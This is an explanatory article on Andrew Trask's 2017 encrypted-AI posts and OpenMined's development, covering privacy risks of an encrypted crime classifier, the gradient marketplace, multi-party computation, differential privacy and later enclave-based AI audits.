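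A dishonest authority could even use the classifier to read messages. Suppose it gives three words the weights 1, 100 and 10,000. If a message contains these words 3, 0 and 7 times, its score is 3 + 0 + 70,000 = 70,003. The authority can recover all three counts by reading the digits in pairs from the right, as long as each count is below 100. With the keys from the n1analytics tutorial, a score can have about 300 digits, enough for about 150 words at once. These could be the names of politicians, medicines or religious groups. Bowditch and colleagues acknowledge that the agency could add an encrypted function that returns the message, but assume that regulations and distrust of its own employees would keep it from wanting to.

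The phone could instead reveal only whether the score is above the threshold. Paillier encryption cannot make this comparison by itself, but the phone and the authority could use an interactive protocol like the ones Bost and colleagues built for medical classifiers. A dishonest authority would then learn much less each time it scored a message, but it could score the same message repeatedly. It could keep the weights 1, 100 and 10,000 and change only the threshold, halving the range of possible scores each time and finding any score below a million in twenty answers. The phone would therefore have to limit how often the authority can score the same message. Even a single answer could reveal whether a message mentions a particular politician.

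Arampatzis (2020), in *Crime Detection*, an article for a security company, suggests that independent experts could test the model as they test drug dogs. An auditor could examine the weights before encryption and sign the encrypted file, and phones could reject any unsigned file. This would stop the authority from secretly replacing the model, but the public would have to trust an auditor whose work it could not see. The auditor's job would also become harder as the model grew from a list of words and weights, which anyone can read, to a large neural network. Nobody can reliably tell what such a network will do by looking at its weights, and tests may miss a response that only a rare input triggers.

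A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would require less trust in an auditor. Garfinkel cites work by Joshua Kroll, who showed that an agency could often use such proofs to demonstrate that it was still following an approved procedure, and that the procedure had certain formal properties, while keeping the details secret. The authority could prove, for example, that every encrypted weight lies between −10 and 10, which would rule out the weights of 100 and 10,000 above. But it could still count a single word by setting that word's weight to 1 and all the others to 0. No one knows how to state the property "detects terrorists but leaves peaceful dissidents alone" mathematically, so no proof could establish it.

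Trask's scheme also needs phones that their owners cannot modify. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a number, so a criminal who controls the phone's software could replace every score with a fresh encryption of a harmless one, and the authority could not tell the difference. The scheme would then mostly monitor people who have no reason to cheat. Heston's version avoids this problem by getting the data from companies, but it works only for data that companies can read or whose accuracy they can guarantee.

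### Privacy beyond security

Monteiro argues that people could have good reason to object even if the authority is honest, the phones are secure and the classifier almost never makes a mistake. Opponents of giving governments access to encrypted data have mostly argued that such access would make everyone less secure, because criminals and hostile states could exploit it too. Monteiro thinks this argument is important but incomplete, because it does not apply to a system that is secure enough, even one that forces a means of surveillance on people whom nobody suspects of anything.

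To show this, Monteiro imagines a law that makes every phone store a key for the police, who would need to seize the phone to use it. The law also bans the police from buying hacking tools. With fewer buyers, the market for undisclosed software flaws might shrink, and phones might become safer overall. If privacy were only a matter of security, such a law would expand privacy, although it would give the state a new way into everyone's phone.

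Apple's plan to scan photos raised the same issue in practice. In August 2021 the company announced software that would check photos on people's devices for known images of child sexual abuse if the photos were stored in iCloud, its online storage service. The system would trigger further checks, including review by a person, only after about 30 matches. Two cryptographers whose assessments Apple published praised the system's protection of privacy. Within 48 hours of the matching code becoming public, other researchers had made harmless images that it wrongly matched with different ones.

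Critics of the plan, including several veterans of earlier disputes over encryption, set out their objections in the report *Bugs in our pockets*. Monteiro notes that they did not claim the plan was riskier than the usual practice of scanning photos on a company's servers. They objected most to scanning everyone's private data all the time, without a warrant or any suspicion. Monteiro suggests that it also matters where the scanning happens, since software on a person's own phone would treat that person as an adversary. Monteiro does not offer a full theory of what privacy protects besides security.

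This objection applies more strongly to Trask's proposal than to Apple's. Apple's software looked for copies of particular illegal images, while a crime detector would have to judge the meaning of any message. A supporter could reply that most travellers accept sniffer dogs, which also check people whom nobody suspects. But a traveller meets the dog briefly and in public, whereas the classifier would be present in every private conversation.

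Apple abandoned the scanner and later introduced end-to-end encryption for iCloud, which prevents the company from reading the stored data. Meanwhile, the European Union had begun to consider on-device scanning as part of a proposed law against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". By early 2026, according to Monteiro, legislators had removed the language making such scanning mandatory, but some critics feared that other provisions could bring the requirement back.

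## From the two posts to OpenMined's early mission

OpenMined was public within weeks of "Safe Crime Detection". The code repository for PySyft, the project's main library, dates from July 18, 2017, six weeks after the post, according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. In *Why OpenMined is Becoming a Role Model for Open-Source Projects*, Sun Yin (2017) recalled first hearing of the project at an event in Toronto that month. By mid-October, OpenMined had over 1,259 chat group members and 58 contributors. OpenMined later explained that programmers had machine learning frameworks and cryptography libraries, but no open-source framework that combined the two for general use.

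Trask added a line near the top of "Building Safe A.I." that directs readers interested in training encrypted networks to OpenMined's PySyft library. The line shows that he saw the library as a continuation of the post, but it doesn't show that he had planned it in March.

The early README, or introductory page, of OpenMined's *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library* says the goal is to let people train encrypted networks without being experts in encryption or deep learning. Its reading list appears to include both of Trask's posts. The first entry, "How to build a fully encrypted AI model (trained on unencrypted data)", is almost the first sentence of the March post. The third, a Python prototype for using encrypted AI to preserve privacy, fits the spam filter in the June post. The list gives no author for either entry, so the match rests on the wording. But the first description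 fits little else from the time, since earlier work had mostly encrypted the data.

The clearest evidence is Trask's account in *OpenMined*, an IBTimes UK article from later in 2017. He described the same exchange he had proposed in March between a company and party A, in which someone trains an encrypted model on their own data and sends it back. He called this the "core piece of functionality" behind OpenMined's marketplace.

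### The gradient marketplace

Suppose a data scientist wants a model that predicts diabetes but has no medical records. In OpenMined's first design, the data scientist would build an untrained model with Syft, which encrypted the model so that the people training it could not steal it. The data scientist would then publish the model through Sonar, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and offer a bounty for training it. A blockchain is a shared database that no single party controls, and a program that runs on one, called a smart contract, can make payments automatically under fixed rules. The models were too big for the blockchain, so Sonar held the bounty and a pointer to the model, as OpenMined explained, while the model was stored on IPFS, a distributed file storage system.

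Each data holder ran a "mine", a program that kept personal data on their own computer and checked Sonar for new models. OpenMined's *Decentralized Machine Learning Client* describes how people could choose which models to train. The mine downloaded a model, trained it locally and returned the gradients. According to a wiki page titled *OpenMined*, Sonar collected the gradients, divided the bounty and delivered the trained model to the data scientist.

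IBTimes UK called this a "Gradient Marketplace" to distinguish it from projects that sold data or finished models. Sun Yin (2017) reported in *Introducing Open Mined* that people's pay would depend on how much their data improved the model's accuracy.

Payment by results is hard to combine with an encrypted model, because only someone with the secret key can measure the model's accuracy. The data scientist is the buyer, so if they hold the key, they also decide how much the sellers have earned and have a reason to understate it. A neutral party could hold the key instead, but everyone would have to trust that party, and OpenMined had chosen a blockchain to avoid central control. The sellers also gave up some privacy, because whoever decrypts their gradients can learn about their data, as the spam filter example showed.

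According to IBTimes UK, the project had two goals. The first, which Trask had already proposed in March, was to let large groups of people train a model without revealing their data. The second was to let individuals keep ownership of the resulting models and a share of the income from them. The second goal was a change from the March post, in which the company kept the network and the other parties kept only their data.

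Trask gave his reasons in the 2018 interview with Bhutani. He described AI as a supply chain that starts with ordinary people's data and ends with the sale of models or their predictions, and said those people control only the start. He thought the chain would be more likely to work in their interests if they owned more of it, and that ownership would become harder to shift the longer they waited. He had told IBTimes UK that he hoped for something like a universal basic income from data. He expected technology to be a smaller obstacle than persuading people to gather their data in one place and train models on it.

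The bounty system only partly met the ownership goal. It paid people for their gradients, but the data scientist still got the finished model. Trask also imagined perhaps 50 people training a useful model together, with a blockchain hosting it and paying its owner. Encryption could protect such a model, but the group would still need rules for dividing ownership.

OpenMined soon abandoned part of this design. On December 10, 2017, it archived *mine.js*, the data holder's program, with a notice citing "changes in strategy and roadmap". In January 2018, the Epicenter podcast episode *OpenMined* still presented the project as a blockchain platform that would pay users. By October, the abstract of a talk Trask gave about OpenMined no longer mentioned a blockchain.

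### From a secret key to secret shares

OpenMined also came to rely less on homomorphic encryption. *Private Deep Learning with MPC* (Dahl, 2017), published a month after "Building Safe A.I.", had rebuilt the post's small networks with an alternative, secure multi-party computation. Dahl explained that multi-party computation needs much less computation than homomorphic encryption but much more communication.

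Dahl's version hides a number by splitting it into three random shares. Suppose the parties keep only remainders after division by 17. The number 5 can become 9, 6 and 7, which add up to 22 and leave a remainder of 5. The number 3 can become 4, 11 and 5. Each of the three parties holds two of the three shares of each number, which is not enough to work out either number.

To add the hidden numbers, 5 and 3, the parties add the matching shares and get 13, 0 and 12. These total 25, and dividing by 17 leaves a remainder of 8, the correct answer. To multiply the numbers, the parties need all nine products of a share of 5 and a share of 3. For each product, some party holds both shares. The party with 9 and 6 from the first number and 4 and 11 from the second calculates 9 × 4 + 9 × 11 + 6 × 4 = 159, which leaves a remainder of 6. The other parties get 3 and 6, and the three results total 15. Each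 party then splits its result into new shares and sends them to the others, so every multiplication requires a round of messages.

This scheme has no secret key to steal, but its security depends on the parties not combining their shares, since any two of them could read everything by doing so.

Dahl also found that Trask's approximation of the sigmoid could make training fail. With the same polynomial, a network learning XOR broke down within 100 rounds, and its error jumped from about 0.5 to more than 10²². Dahl guessed that Trask had avoided this by starting with small weights and taking small steps. A polynomial fitted to the sigmoid between −10 and 10 solved the problem. The network then trained for 10,000 rounds and got seven of the eight possible inputs right.

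In 2017, Trask was already planning to use both homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation. He told IBTimes UK that homomorphic encryption was good for small models, which he said most data scientists use, and that multi-party computation was much more feasible for big ones.

Trask still presented this work as AI safety a year later. *Building safe artificial intelligence with OpenMined* (Trask, 2018), the abstract for a London conference talk, lists four "fundamental tools of technical AI safety". They are homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation, federated learning (which trains a model on data that stays with its holders) and differential privacy (which adds noise to results to hide any one person's data). The title recalls the March post, but the abstract mentions user privacy and AI governance, not superintelligence. In the same month as the abstract, Trask told Bhutani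 that solving privacy was how to promote "safe" machine learning. None of the four tools changes what an AI is trying to do, which was one of the readers' objections to the first post.

The London talk included a demonstration of training with both the model and the data encrypted. OpenMined published a tutorial on this in 2019, *Encrypted Training with PyTorch + PySyft*. In it, a server owns the model, and two workers, Alice and Bob, each hold some of the handwritten digits from MNIST. The server splits every weight into two shares and gives one to each worker, and the workers split their images and labels in the same way. Another computer supplies the cryptographic material they need. After training, the workers return their shares of the weights, and the server combines them to get the finished model.

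The network had about 109,000 weights and trained on 640 images. It classified 47% of 640 test images correctly after one pass through the training images and 95% after twenty. Training on a batch of 64 images took 3.2 seconds, about 250 times as long as the 13 milliseconds it took without encryption. Much of the delay came from the network's ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and so have to check the sign of a hidden number. Replacing ReLU with a quadratic function reduced the time per batch to 1.2 seconds.

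Even the slower version processed 20 images a second, slightly more than Mihara's homomorphic training did in 2026, although its network was over fifteen times larger. But multi-party computation requires the computers to stay in contact throughout training, and OpenMined warned that a dishonest participant could sabotage it by corrupting the shares.

### Answering questions about hidden data

By 2020 Trask was presenting encryption as one of several tools for a broader purpose. In his MIT lecture *Privacy Preserving AI*, he asked whether people could "answer questions using data that we cannot see". A researcher who wants to train a tumour classifier, for example, could send the model to a hospital's computer and leave the scans where they are. Google already used this method, called federated learning, to train the word suggestions on phone keyboards. Trask stressed that federated learning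 is not secure by itself, because a model can memorise its training data and reproduce it.

He therefore added differential privacy, which he explained with a survey about an embarrassing secret. Each person flips a coin in private. They answer honestly if it lands heads, and if it lands tails they flip again and let the second flip decide between yes and no. If a fraction p of people have the secret, the expected share of yes answers is p/2 + 1/4. If 55% say yes, the researcher can estimate that p is 60%, but nobody can tell whether a particular yes was honest.

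This still left the model unprotected, which was the problem Trask had addressed in March 2017. He gave the example of sending a $10 million healthcare model to a thousand hospitals. He now proposed multi-party computation, with both the model and the data encrypted. He preferred it to homomorphic encryption partly because anyone who trains on homomorphically encrypted data has to keep using the same key afterwards. He said predictions were about 13 times slower with multi-party computation, and called this "inconvenient but not deadly".

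Trask also valued what he called "shared governance". In the version he described, nobody can decrypt a number unless everyone who holds a share of it agrees, whereas "Building Safe A.I." had left the decision to decrypt to one human with a key.

Later in 2020, Trask and colleagues developed these ideas into a framework called structured transparency, which combines privacy tools so that people can use information for an agreed purpose without making it available for other purposes. In *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Trask (2023) applied this approach to audits of AI companies, which worry that outside researchers will see trade secrets and users' data. He compared a good audit to a sniffer dog and cited "Safe Crime Detection" in support. For example, an auditor could combine a company's records with health records, without seeing either, to study whether an AI system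 affects its users' mental health.

The June post proposed that a state inspect its citizens this way, whereas here outsiders inspect a company. The company can read the auditor's program before it runs, which removes one of the main objections to the crime detector. But the company can also refuse to run it, so a law or public pressure may be needed to get awkward questions answered.

In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues tried such a procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that proves which program it is running and keeps outsiders from reading the data inside. A researcher wrote the test using made-up stand-ins for the model and the data. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code before the enclave received the real files. The process took 28 minutes,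 including just over one minute for the transfer and computation. Enclaves slow a computation by less than 5%, but users have to trust the hardware instead of relying on mathematics alone.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) counts this trial among the work that has brought routine outside audits "within reach". But the test was modest. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had any real secrets to protect.

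OpenMined now describes its mission as creating "the public network for non-public information", and several ideas from 2017 survive in its work. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside organisations had tested one of Google's Gemini models in an enclave without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. PySyft coordinated the tests, which protected the model from its users, as Trask had wanted to do in March 2017. A US government centre had agreed in March 2026 to research similar methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* describes what the project calls its primary technical goal, which continues the idea of individual ownership. Data owners would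 decide how much to contribute to each AI prediction, and users would choose which sources to rely on. OpenMined's *The Rights and Attribution Layer for AI* describes a related protocol that offers publishers rewards for their content, much as the marketplace offered bounties for gradients. OpenMined still hopes to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it now wants to divide that control among many data owners instead of giving one person a key.
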